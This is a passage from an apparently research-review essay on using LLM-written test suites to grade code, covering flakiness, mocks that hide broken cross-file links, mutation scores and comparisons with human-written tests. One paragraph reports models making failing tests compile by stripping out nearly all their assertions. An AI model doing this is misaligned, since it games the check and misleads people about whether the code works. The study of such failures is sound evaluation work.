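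In published results, overall scores vary little between runs, though individual results can change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid tests changed between runs for ten requirements. *Testuary* (2026) also found little variation in overall scores across three repetitions. In *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026), the generated tests found the same bugs in every repetition, with one exception. This is stronger evidence of stability than a steady average, which can hide changes in individual results. Rewording the prompt also had little effect in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), where the accuracy of generated tests had a standard deviation of at most about 3 points across four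 wordings.

*Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* repeated the whole process of writing and evaluating tests three times, and its ranking of three test-writing methods stayed the same. It also ran each generated assertion three times and found no flaky ones. A suite can therefore be stable once written, even if generating another would produce different tests.

Benchmark makers can keep verdicts stable by generating the tests once and reusing them for every model. The scores still depend on which suite they happened to generate, and that suite may catch one model's typical mistakes more often than another's. If each company generated its own suite, the scores would not be comparable.

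### Rewrites that preserve behaviour

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied what happens when the code changes. They used 22,374 variants of short Java and Python programs and eight models, in these steps:

1. A model wrote a suite for a program. The researchers kept the program only if every test passed.
2. They made small edits to it. Some altered its behaviour, such as shortening a loop by one step. Others did not, such as renaming a variable or adding an `else` branch that does nothing.
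3. The same model wrote a new suite for each edited version in a fresh session, without seeing the original program or its tests.
4. They ran the new suite on the edited version.

The models therefore regenerated their test suites each time. The researchers reused the old suites only to check the harmless edits, and the edited programs passed all the tests.

On average, 79% of the new tests passed after edits that preserved behaviour and 66.5% after edits that altered it. After the behaviour-preserving edits, the pass rate ranged from 56% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model, to 91% for GPT-5 Mini. Only 18% of the new tests ran the same lines of code as a test in the old suite. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns than on what the code does.

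However, the study did not have models write new tests for unchanged code as a control. The starting pass rate was 100% only because the researchers had discarded every program with a failing test. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 2,155 Python programs to produce 100 suites without a failure, so some of those suites probably passed by luck, and a second attempt at the same program would often have failed. Both the fall from 100% to 79% and the low share of matching tests combine this luck with the effect of the edits.

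The lower rate after behaviour-changing edits can also be interpreted differently. One program counted distinct strings, and the edit made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2's test gave it ten different strings and expected 10, but the edited program returned 9. Over 99% of the tests that failed after such edits passed on the original program. These tests are wrong if the edit is a deliberate new requirement, but if it is a bug, they are the tests a grader needs, and they would count as successes in a mutation score. Failures after harmless edits can't be justified this way, because the correct answers had not changed.

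A benchmark that uses one fixed suite avoids most of this trouble, but a rewrite can still break a test that depends on the code's structure. *SemaDiff* (2026) notes that unit tests often rely on details that refactoring changes, as the Pylint tests relied on the name `get_annotation`. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), where a model repeatedly rewrote Java code to make it more readable, researchers often couldn't run the existing tests directly because methods had new names. With a setup that accounted for the renaming, 98% of the test runs passed. When the researchers inspected the failures, they typically found that the rewrite had broken an edge case such as empty input, so a test failure after a supposedly harmless rewrite may indicate a real bug.

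### What the remedies leave unfixed

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to run each one several times on the reference solution and drop any whose result changes. Egashira and colleagues run their suites three times, which would catch only 27% of tests that fail 10% of the time. Berndt and colleagues calculate that 30 runs would catch 99% of tests that fail 15% of the time, but only 3% of those that fail 0.1% of the time. In the 770-test example, dropping every test that failed at least once in 30 runs would lower the accidental rejection rate from 54% to about 53%. Even 10,000 runs missed some flaky tests in earlier work that Gültekin and colleagues describe. Reruns also take a lot of computing time. SAP spends 500 hours of it a day on them for one part of its SAP HANA testing.

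Dropping flaky tests also removes whatever they checked. Several of the flaky tests that Mistral Large wrote concerned how databases handle parallel threads and locks. Without them, a submission with a locking bug is more likely to pass. Generating a replacement suite doesn't reliably help either. When GPT-4o rewrote the DuckDB tests, 37 of its 42 flaky tests reappeared in the first rewrite and 40 in the second.

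A grader can instead rerun failing submissions and accept any that pass on a later attempt. One retry would cut the 54% to 29% if the failures are independent. But retries also help programs that are themselves unreliable. A wrong program whose threads collide on half of all runs would pass 75% of the time with one retry.

Another option is to tolerate a few failed tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with 16 generated tests per problem. Of the programs that passed all 16, 87% were correct, compared with 54% of those that passed 12 to 15. Requiring all 16 passes would reject the correct programs in the second group, while accepting that group would let in nearly as many incorrect ones. Writing more tests doesn't clearly help either, since *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* found almost no link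 between the number of tests in a generated suite and its mutation score. Each extra test also adds a risk of accidental failure.

Isolation, which means running every test in a fresh container, often without internet access, prevents leftover files and network faults from affecting the result. It doesn't fix a test that expects unordered rows in a fixed order, and all 115 flaky tests in the database study appeared despite separate containers. Isolation can also cause correct programs to fail. Ding's team chose 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the reference solution changes the version of a software library. They stored the libraries the reference solution needed and cut off network access. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted now failed, some because they used a different version of a library. All six passed once the researchers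 added the libraries each patch needed.

A fixed seed makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time. With a fixed seed, the DuckDB test that expects exactly 250 would give the same verdict on every run, though that verdict might be a failure. A seed has no effect on clocks, networks or the order in which threads run. A correct submission may also draw its random numbers in a different order from the reference solution and get different values from the same seed.

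Checking a generated test against the reference solution can't reveal flakiness that appears only with other programs. Suppose a task asks for a document's tags in any order, and the reference solution happens to sort them alphabetically. If a generated test expects alphabetical order, the reference solution will pass it every time. A correct submission that stores the tags in a Python set can return them in a different order on each run, so it will sometimes pass the test and sometimes fail.

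## Why do generated tests miss dependencies between files?

In a real project, a function in one file often relies on code in several others. Some generated tests don't run because they name a file, class or function that doesn't exist. Others run and pass without using the connection between files that a submission broke. Agents that can search a project and run code have made the first failure much rarer, but there is little sign that they have done the same for the second, which is harder to spot because the test results look normal.

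### What a test needs from other files

Suppose a shop keeps its tax rate in one file and works out its bills in another:

```
# settings.py
def load():
    return {"tax_rate": 0.20}

# billing.py
import settings

def total(price):
    return price * (1 + settings.load()["tax_rate"])
```

Testing `total` looks like a local task, but as *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out, such a test depends on much of the surrounding project:

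- It has to import `billing` by the right path, which depends on how the project arranges its folders.
- It has to build any objects the function needs. If `total` took an `Invoice` instead of a price, the test would have to create one with arguments that the `Invoice` class accepts.
- It needs the right configuration. A price of 100 gives a bill of 120 only if the rate is 20%.
- It has to allow for shared state. If `load` kept the settings in memory, a test that changed the rate could affect every later test.
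- It may have to run the callers of the changed code. A submission that edits only `settings.py` can break `billing.py`.

The Django patch to session encoding, which broke an existing decoding function, did similar damage.

### How a stand-in hides a broken connection

Many tests avoid the other file altogether by using a stand-in, a simple replacement for some other part of the program. Programmers usually call it a mock. This test replaces the settings:

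```
import billing, settings

def fake_load():
    return {"tax_rate": 0.20}

def test_total():
    settings.load = fake_load
    assert billing.total(100) == 120
```

Suppose the task is to add a lower tax rate for food, and a submission also renames `tax_rate` to `standard_rate`. If it changes the name only in `settings.py`, the program crashes on every bill because `billing.py` still uses `tax_rate`. The test passes anyway because the stand-in supplies the old name. If the submission changes the name in both files, the program works but the test fails.

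| Where the submission changes the name | Real program | Test with the stand-in | Test with the real settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settings.py` only | crashes | passes | fails |
| both files | works | fails | passes |

The stand-in therefore causes a false acceptance in one case and a false rejection in the other. If the reference solution kept the old name, running the test on it would not reveal either problem. Deliberately breaking the connection, by renaming the setting only in `settings.py` and checking whether any test fails, would reveal the false acceptance.

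Stand-ins have good uses. For example, a test that used the shop's real settings would fail whenever the shop changed its tax rate. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, cite earlier research in which 83% of the tests with stand-ins used them because the real dependency was unreliable, unavailable or hard to set up.

A stand-in can also record how the program uses it, so a test can catch some faults that checking the output would miss. Ning and colleagues give the example of a payment function that should contact the bank again only after a timeout. The stand-in for the bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A correct function stops there, while a faulty one makes a third call. Both report that the payment succeeded, so the test can catch the fault only by checking that the function called the bank exactly twice.

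Even that test assumes that the real bank behaves like the stand-in. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), a report on building software with AI, describes a case where a similar assumption was wrong. One feature silently produced empty output because a length limit had cut off a language model's response. The tests couldn't detect this because they used a stand-in for the model. The developers found the fault by running the real system.

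Agents seem to add stand-ins more often than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a stand-in, compared with 26% of the rest. The gap was slightly smaller, 36% against 28%, in projects where agents were more active. Hora and Robbes identified stand-ins by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code and did not judge whether each one was necessary, so their results don't prove that agents overuse them.

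### Tests that do not run

*MultiFileTest* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the first failure in detail. It used 60 small projects, 20 each in Python, Java and JavaScript. Each project had 2 to 15 files that depended on one another and fewer than 1,600 lines in total. Eleven models, from the small open model CodeLlama to Gemini 3.0 Pro, received each project in full and wrote tests for all its files without running the tests.

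Gemini 3.0 Pro did best overall, but its test suites ran for only 85% of the Python projects, 80% of the Java projects and 70% of the JavaScript projects. When a suite did not run, all its tests counted as wrong and its coverage as zero.

Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of mechanical error. An executability error stops the whole suite. In an example from the 2025 preprint of *MultiFileTest*, a project has a file named `stock.py`, but the test tries to import from `stock.stock`, as if `stock` were a folder, so Python stops before running any tests. A cascade error lets the suite start but makes many tests fail for the same reason. Another suite in the preprint used NumPy, a mathematics library, without importing it, so otherwise sound tests failed.

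Java caused the most trouble because its compiler checks names and types strictly. Models called methods that did not exist, tried to access private members of a class, and misused mocking tools. Some Java tests also did not mock the user's keyboard input, so the run ended abruptly.

The researchers then corrected the mechanical errors by hand without changing the tests' logic. The Python projects needed only about two to six changed lines each. Separately, each model got one chance to repair its own tests using their error messages. The table gives validity rates, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

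| Language | Tests | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | as written | 43% | 77% |
| Python | repaired by hand | 65% | 90% |
| Python | repaired by the model | 46% | 91% |
| Java | as written | 25% | 62% |
| Java | repaired by hand | 59% | 67% |
| Java | repaired by the model | 33% | 67% |
| JavaScript | as written | 55% | 68% |
| JavaScript | repaired by hand | 74% | 89% |
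| JavaScript | repaired by the model | 55% | 79% |

Small mistakes caused much of the poor performance. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, changing an average of 1.8 lines per Python project raised line coverage from 76% to 91%. In Java, the share of valid tests from the older model CodeQwen1.5 rose from zero to 60%, level with GPT-4 Turbo. A ranking of models by the tests they write can therefore depend heavily on which models get the import lines right.

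Gemini 3.0 Pro repaired its own Python and Java tests about as well as people did, but most other models did worse. When OpenAI's o1 tried to repair its JavaScript tests, their validity rate fell from 87% to 54%, as it returned about half as many tests and fewer of its suites ran.

After the manual repairs, the most common remaining error was a wrong expected result. Wang and colleagues did not put faults into the projects, so their study doesn't measure how often the working tests would catch a broken connection between files. Coverage doesn't measure this either, since the billing test with the stand-in covers every line of `total`.

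### Older models and private code

Compilation failures used to be even more common. *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation* (Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 216,300 tests for 690 Java classes. Up to 86% failed to compile, largely because they used invented names and dependencies or called real code incorrectly. Prompts that guided the models through several lines of reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or earlier, so the 86% figure is mainly of historical interest.

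*Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation* (2026) reports that tests written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 97.2% branch coverage for single methods but only 35.2% for whole files. The most useful information for repairing a model's tests seems to be about the surrounding code. In *YATE* (2025), feedback such as which other classes a class depends on helped more than feedback about coverage.

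Models may already know the files of a popular public project from their training data. Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, avoided this by using part of SAP HANA, a large commercial database whose code is private. Four models wrote complete test suites for its C++ files. When a test file did not compile, the model got the compiler's error messages and could try again up to ten times. In one version of the experiment, the models also saw the header files, which declare the classes and functions that the code uses. The results for GPT-5 were:

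| What GPT-5 saw | Compiled at first | Compiled after repair | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | 27.0% | 87.3% | 46.1% | 10.3% |
| Source and header files | 33.3% | 97.6% | 60.9% | 25.1% |

Repair almost eliminated the tests that didn't compile, but the final suite still missed three quarters of the faults. Versions of the human-written suite with many of their tests removed killed 30% and 34% of the mutants. Giving GPT-5 the header files more than doubled its mutation score, which suggests that it had been missing information from outside the file. However, the mutants were ordinary ones and didn't specifically break connections between files.

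During repeated repairs, Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made a test compile by removing most of what it checked. One such test created a list of three numbers and confirmed that the list contained them.

On LevelDB, a small open-source database, suites from all four models killed 100% of the mutants when the models saw only the source files, while the human-written suite killed 53%. Bekmyradov suspects that the models had memorized LevelDB's public tests. That is plausible, but SAP HANA is also far larger and more complex, so comparing the two databases can't isolate the effect of memorization. The perfect scores are also suspicious because the suites ran only 63–83% of LevelDB's lines, and a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. Either all the mutants were in lines that the suites ran, or something other than the faults made tests fail.

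### What agents fix and what they leave

An agent can look up a name before using it. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes an agent that explores a project's folders, then writes, runs and revises tests. The agents in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) also have a map of how the project's functions, classes and files depend on one another. If a test still contains a wrong name, running it produces an error that the agent can correct. But when a test bypasses a connection between files, there is no error to show the agent that something is missing.

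Ning and colleagues took 165 test suites from real Java and Python projects, removed the stand-ins and the checks on how the program used them, and asked models to write them again. DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own produced passing tests for 44% of the Java suites. Inside three agents, the same model did so for 71–89%, and nearly all the remaining failures came from a five-minute time limit. Python left less room for improvement because the model alone already passed 86.5% of the tests.

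Running the model inside an agent did not consistently make the stand-ins more faithful. Ning and colleagues scored how well the stand-ins' return values and errors matched those in the reference tests, with 100 as a perfect match. In Python, the model scored 64 on its own and about 50 inside each agent. The time limit doesn't explain the lower scores, because one agent finished 96% of the Python suites and still scored 49. With more time, the agents produced more passing tests but not more faithful stand-ins. The agents also did not consistently get better at detecting faults in how a program calls its dependencies.

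A stand-in can differ from the reference and still be reasonable, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad test. The agents also couldn't look up what the real code returns, because the researchers had removed the dependencies' code to imitate cases where it is unavailable. Agents with access to the whole project might write better stand-ins, or not need them.

Two smaller studies gave agents that access, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues tried the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5 Mini on four of their projects. It produced running tests for three but not for the fourth, where errors in its stand-ins remained after ten rounds of repair. In *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests for 15 student projects, both on its own and inside three coding tools. The agents could read each project and run their tests as they went. Their tests covered common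 features such as databases and logins more often than features that connect several systems.

Reviewers in *VibeCheck* reported missing cases in 83–99% of the test files, depending on the tool, and errors that would stop tests from running in 36–76%. The second range is surprisingly high, given that the agents had been able to run the tests. Some of these errors may be false alarms, because the reviewers were the same model running in the other tools and no person checked their reports.

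Some automated methods would miss a broken connection even if their tests ran well, because they look only inside the changed function or class, as *SWE-ABS* does. If a submission changed only `load`, such a method could test every value that `load` returns without ever computing a bill. A test of the whole program, like the reference tests that Egashira and colleagues use, checks only input and output and leaves the real connections in place. If a submission renamed the setting only in `settings.py`, a test that ran the real program to compute the bill on a price of 100 would fail immediately.

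## Do generated tests catch as many wrong programs as human-written tests?

Generated tests can miss other kinds of fault besides broken connections between files, and the evidence on whether they catch as many faults overall as human-written tests is mixed. In the closest comparison so far, tests by recent Claude models caught about as many faults as tests from Django and pandas, two large projects with mostly human-written tests. But when agents write a complete suite from a specification, even the best agent's suite misses close to half the faults, and nobody has measured how many a person's would miss on the same task.

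Current models are much better at writing tests that pass correct programs than at writing tests that fail wrong ones.

### Faults that break one requirement

The 165 applications in *TestSuiteBench* are command-line programs in Rust, Go, C and C++, which Egashira and colleagues took from ProgramBench. Each has a reference program and a reference test suite, with a median of 679 tests. A model wrote a specification from those tests, and the agents under study see only this specification. Egashira and colleagues built the mutants as follows:

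1. They picked up to six reference tests for each section of the specification.
2. For each of these target tests, an agent changed the reference program so that it broke the tested requirement.
3. They ran the reference suite on the results and kept the three best mutants per section, preferring those that failed the target test and few others.
4. An agent narrowed any fault that still affected unrelated tests.
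5. They dropped mutants that passed their target test or failed more than 20% of the other tests.

This left an average of 74 mutants per application, and 73% of them failed exactly one reference test. One comes from ast-grep, a tool that searches code for patterns. The specification lets a user search several files at once, but the mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault with a test that used two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it.

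The table gives each agent's results. The fourth column is for a separate task, in which the agents wrote the application itself from the same specification.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost of the tests per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
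| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were valid about as often as GPT-6 Astra's but killed far fewer mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify." The agents clearly understood most of the requirements, since their programs passed most of the reference tests. But a program's score counts every easy requirement it meets, while a test suite's score counts only the narrow faults it catches, so the percentage of reference tests passed is not directly comparable to the percentage of mutants killed.

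An older study, *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also found that test suites can miss many mutants even when most of their tests are correct. In it, 12 models wrote tests for 3,909 complex Python functions. On average, 41% of the tests were correct and the suites killed 40% of the mutants. On an earlier benchmark of simpler programs, 92% of the tests were correct, but the suites killed only 50%.

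### Why valid tests miss faults

Some of the generated suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Its tests killed 31.3% of the mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, which cost about five times as much.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* found only a weak link between the number of tests in a suite and the real bugs it detects. This seems to conflict with the result above, but each suite in that study tested a single method, usually with about ten tests. An application can have hundreds of requirements, and an agent that writes too few tests has to leave some of them untested.

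Claude Opus 5's suites were only 9% smaller than the reference suites, so size is a much weaker explanation for its misses. Opus often tested the right features but not in the right combination. For example, one ast-grep mutant fails to find JavaScript `await` expressions when the user doesn't say where to search. Opus tested `await` in Python and tested JavaScript with a different pattern, but it named a file to search every time.

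The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a program gains options. A program with ten on-off options has 45 pairs of options and 1,024 ways to set all ten. No suite can try everything, so the test writer has to guess which combinations are likely to go wrong.

Other tests used a suitable input but checked the output too loosely. One application can generate a script that completes commands in Elvish, a command-line shell. The mutant generates a script for a different shell, Zsh, instead. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

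Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference program, which it could run to get the right output for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants killed barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The reference program doesn't show which inputs are worth testing. They did not repeat the experiment with Claude Opus 5, which might have made better use of the program.

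By contrast, test suites in the study by Hamidi and colleagues often triggered a fault but missed it because the expected value was wrong. The agents in *TestSuiteBench* got most expected values right, so their choice of inputs mattered more. These agents also had unusually good specifications. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications for 30 applications with the developers' own documentation, the share of mutants that Sol's tests killed fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

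### Agents wrote the reference suites too

Claude Opus 5's 55.5% does not show how it compares with people, because an agent wrote the reference suites for ProgramBench. The agent used each project's existing tests and the program's behaviour as a guide, and ProgramBench's makers then audited the suites. The suites kill 100% of the mutants only because Egashira and colleagues discarded every mutant that its target test missed.

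Any other suite is at a disadvantage. A random half of the reference tests would miss about half of the mutants that only one test can catch. Those missed mutants make up 36% of all mutants, so the half suite would score no more than about 64% on average. A new suite written by an experienced tester might also score well below 100%.

Some mutants could also be too closely tied to one test. In a trial without special instructions, the agent made a mutant that failed only when a user added three domains with the exact names used in the target test. Egashira and colleagues told the agent to change the program's logic instead, and they removed mutants that depended on particular values. This makes the faults more realistic, but they may still not resemble the mistakes in real submissions.

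### Expert programmers against older models

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, a benchmark that included human test writers. It uses 500 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 100,000 wrong programs that contestants submitted. Test writers supply only inputs, and correct programs provide the expected outputs, so the benchmark measures how well inputs expose faults, without the risk that a test expects the wrong output.

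It has two tasks. In one, the test writer sees a problem and a particular wrong program and has a single attempt to find an input that makes it fail. Two expert programmers succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the best model, Qwen3-32B. In the other, the test writer sees only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs to catch as many wrong programs as possible:

| Inputs per problem | Experts | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
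|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 74.1% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 95.7% | 80.0% |

The second task is much closer to writing a grader, since a benchmark's test writer doesn't know which wrong programs models will submit. On that task, the experts led Qwen3-32B by only 1.5 points with 20 inputs. The large gap on the first task reflects the ability to analyse somebody else's mistake more than the ability to write a grader.

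The human figures come from two people and 20 problems, while the models attempted all 500, so a lead of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are useful mainly as history, and the gap of almost 50 points may not match the current difference between models and people.

### When the test writer makes the same mistakes

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming contest problems, each with about 37 wrong human submissions. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of its tests were invalid, and the rest often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 tests that paired random inputs with a correct program's outputs caught about 83% of the wrong programs.

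Adding more tests soon stopped helping because the tests tended to catch the same programs. Ma and colleagues describe this with a formula. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, n the number of tests and ρ the average correlation between their results. The suite then works roughly like a smaller number of independent tests:

**effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

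**share of wrong programs caught ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number of tests)**

Suppose each test has a 20% chance of catching a wrong program. Fifty independent tests would catch almost all wrong programs. If the correlation between tests is 0.1, the same 50 tests are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and catch 85%. Doubling the suite to 100 tests raises this to 87%, and adding more tests could not raise it above 89%.

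Ma and colleagues also found that wrong programs written by models failed similar sets of tests, while those written by people varied widely in which tests they failed. Suites built mainly from model output missed many more of the human mistakes. Some of the similarity is to be expected, since a few models will vary less than thousands of contestants. The test-generation experiments used three open models, two from the same developer.

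For a benchmark that grades only models, it does not matter much by itself if the tests miss mistakes that humans make. A suite aimed at typical model mistakes could even be an advantage. But a model's tests may leave out the same cases that its programs fail to handle. For example, its program may crash on an empty list, and none of its tests may include one. In the experiments, models' programs did much better on the models' own tests than on AtCoder's official ones.

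Shared mistakes can also favour one model over another. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of tasks, and a suite written by A accepts every correct program. If it also accepts 30% of A's wrong programs but only 15% of B's, A scores 72% and B scores 66%. A leads by six points because it wrote the tests, even though no step of the grading compares A's programs with B's.

Using tests from several models should catch more wrong programs, but perhaps not many more. In *TestSuiteBench*, Claude Opus 5's tests killed 54% of mutants, and adding the suites from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to only 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, their combined suites would have killed about 82%. The models may tend to miss the same kinds of bugs, or some mutants may be hard for any test writer to catch. Distinguishing these explanations would require human-written suites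 for the same applications.

Ma and colleagues' own remedy, SAGA, gives a model examples of human work. The model studies ten correct programs for each problem and compares contestants' failed attempts with their later corrections. It then writes scripts that produce test inputs, and a correct program supplies the outputs. The table compares SAGA with other methods on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests per problem:

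| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems where the suite caught every known wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, where a model writes the tests | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus, which alters existing inputs | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Even with SAGA, at least one wrong program passed the tests on about two thirds of the problems. SAGA also uses the same kind of contest submissions to write its tests as are used to score them. If some submissions were used for both, its score is too high. A new benchmark might not have any failed human attempts to use.

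### Bugs that the existing tests had already missed

A comparison on real Python bugs, however, seems to strongly favor generated tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used 29 bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of past bugs in public projects. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 (69%), and the projects' human-written tests caught 5 (17.2%). The two sets of tests covered similar shares of the code, so coverage does not explain the difference.

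Much of the model's advantage comes from the information it had. It could see a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, while the human tests were general, written before the bug or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a direct comparison would need people with the same information. They conclude only that models are useful for writing a test when somebody fixes a known bug, not that models write better tests than people.

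The choice of bugs also puts the existing tests at a disadvantage. Suppose developers make 100 mistakes, and their tests catch 80 before anyone else sees the code. Only the other 20 can become bugs in the project's history. If a researcher then runs the old tests on those 20, they will catch almost none. If a model's tests catch 14 of the 20, they will appear far better, although the old tests caught 80 of the original 100 and nobody knows how many of those 80 the model's tests would have caught.

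The choice of bugs also suggests that the 17.2% understates what people can do. Vathana and colleagues included a bug only if the project had at least one test that failed before the fix. Developers had therefore apparently written a test that exposed each bug, but the comparison used more general tests instead. It would be fairer to compare a model that has seen the patch with the test that a developer wrote after seeing the same patch.

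For eight functions in the study, a researcher and the model worked from the same information. The study compared features such as length and coverage on those functions, but it measured fault detection only on the 29 bugs. With so few bugs, even the model's own detection rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval of about 51% to 83%).

### Claude's tests compared with Django's and pandas'

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests*, avoided the problem of escaped bugs by looking at tests that developers had added alongside a code change. The AI-written tests came from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks, along with its 1,423 tests. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for them. The human-written tests came from Django and pandas.

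Leith scored hundreds of individual tests from each project in three ways. The first was to undo the code change that came with a test and check whether the test then failed. The second was to put small faults into the changed lines, and the third was to put them anywhere in the relevant code that the test ran.

| Project | Main author of the tests | Tests that noticed the undone change | Mutants killed in the changed lines | Mutants killed in the wider code |
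|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.6% | 53.2% | 46.3% |
| Django | people | 97.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| pandas | people | 95.4% | 45.0% | 45.7% |

The differences are small and do not consistently favour either side. On the first measure, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 points worse than Django's, at 95% confidence. Leith also ran the whole Extractor suite, which killed 58.8% of the mutants, and the suite for a part of Django of similar size, which killed 58.3%.

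On the third measure, tests that Claude models helped write for two other projects killed 58.8% of the mutants in AWX, a tool for managing computer systems, and 44.8% in Quay, which stores software packages. Django's figure falls between them, about five points above Quay's. Each set of tests ran on its own project's code, so part of any difference may come from faults being easier to detect in some projects than in others.

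The tests also had similar weaknesses. AI reviewers found assertions that could be stricter in 14% of the Extractor tests, 11% of Django's and 9% of pandas'. One Extractor test was meant to show that a search chooses an exact match over a partial one, but its data contained only one item, so either kind of match gave the same answer. A Django test was meant to check for both an error and a warning, but the error prevents the warning check from running because of the order in which Python ends the two checks. The test would therefore pass even if somebody deleted the warning.

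This is good evidence that Claude's tests can catch later damage to a program about as well as people's tests do. It is weaker evidence about grading, because every test had to pass on the project's existing code before Leith scored it. Claude wrote both the code and the tests for Extractor. If it misunderstood a requirement, its test could require the wrong behavior, as many generated tests did in the experiments by Charoosaei and colleagues. Such a test could still get a full score.

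An undone change is also an easy fault for tests to catch. If the change added a function, undoing it removes the function, and any test of that function fails immediately. Three flawed Extractor tests counted as effective for this reason. A wrong submission to a benchmark usually contains the new function but gets one of its cases wrong.

### Fewer and more precise tests

*TestSuiteBench* rewards agents for testing many requirements. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, found a different pattern when they asked agents to fill particular gaps in a project's tests. Their benchmark has 90 such tasks. An agent has to pass three checks:

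- Its list of added tests must describe them accurately.
- Its tests must pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replace the relevant code with a version that does nothing.
- A language model must find that the tests cover all the required cases on a list that experts wrote.

GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent scored highest, at 44.4%. When every model used the same simple agent, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% and Minimax M2.5, an open model, scored 18.6%. The better models tended to write fewer tests and target the gaps more precisely. Strong and weak models differed most often in how many of the required cases they covered.

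Some tests passed even when a whole function had been replaced with one that does nothing, a much cruder fault than a *TestSuiteBench* mutant. One task involved a function that processes email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The altered function does nothing and returns 0. GPT-5.4 tested the case where all the messages have already been read. The correct function also returns 0 and leaves the messages alone in that case, so the tests passed on both versions. The experts' solution used cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages, which shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one.

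The scoring may favour small suites. Raghavendra and colleagues designed the check to penalise unrelated tests, apparently by requiring every new test to fail on the altered code. If so, an agent can fail the task because of one extra test that passes on both versions. The same test would do little harm in a grader, because one failing test is enough to reject a wrong program. GPT-5.4's test of already-read messages might even catch a submission that processes them twice. Precise tests are easier for people to maintain, but a grader also needs enough of them to cover different mistakes.

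*SWE Atlas* does not show how people would score under the same conditions. Experts wrote the tasks and the reference solutions, and each solution had to pass the checks before the task entered the benchmark. The reference solutions therefore have a 100% success rate by design, as do the reference suites in *TestSuiteBench*.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

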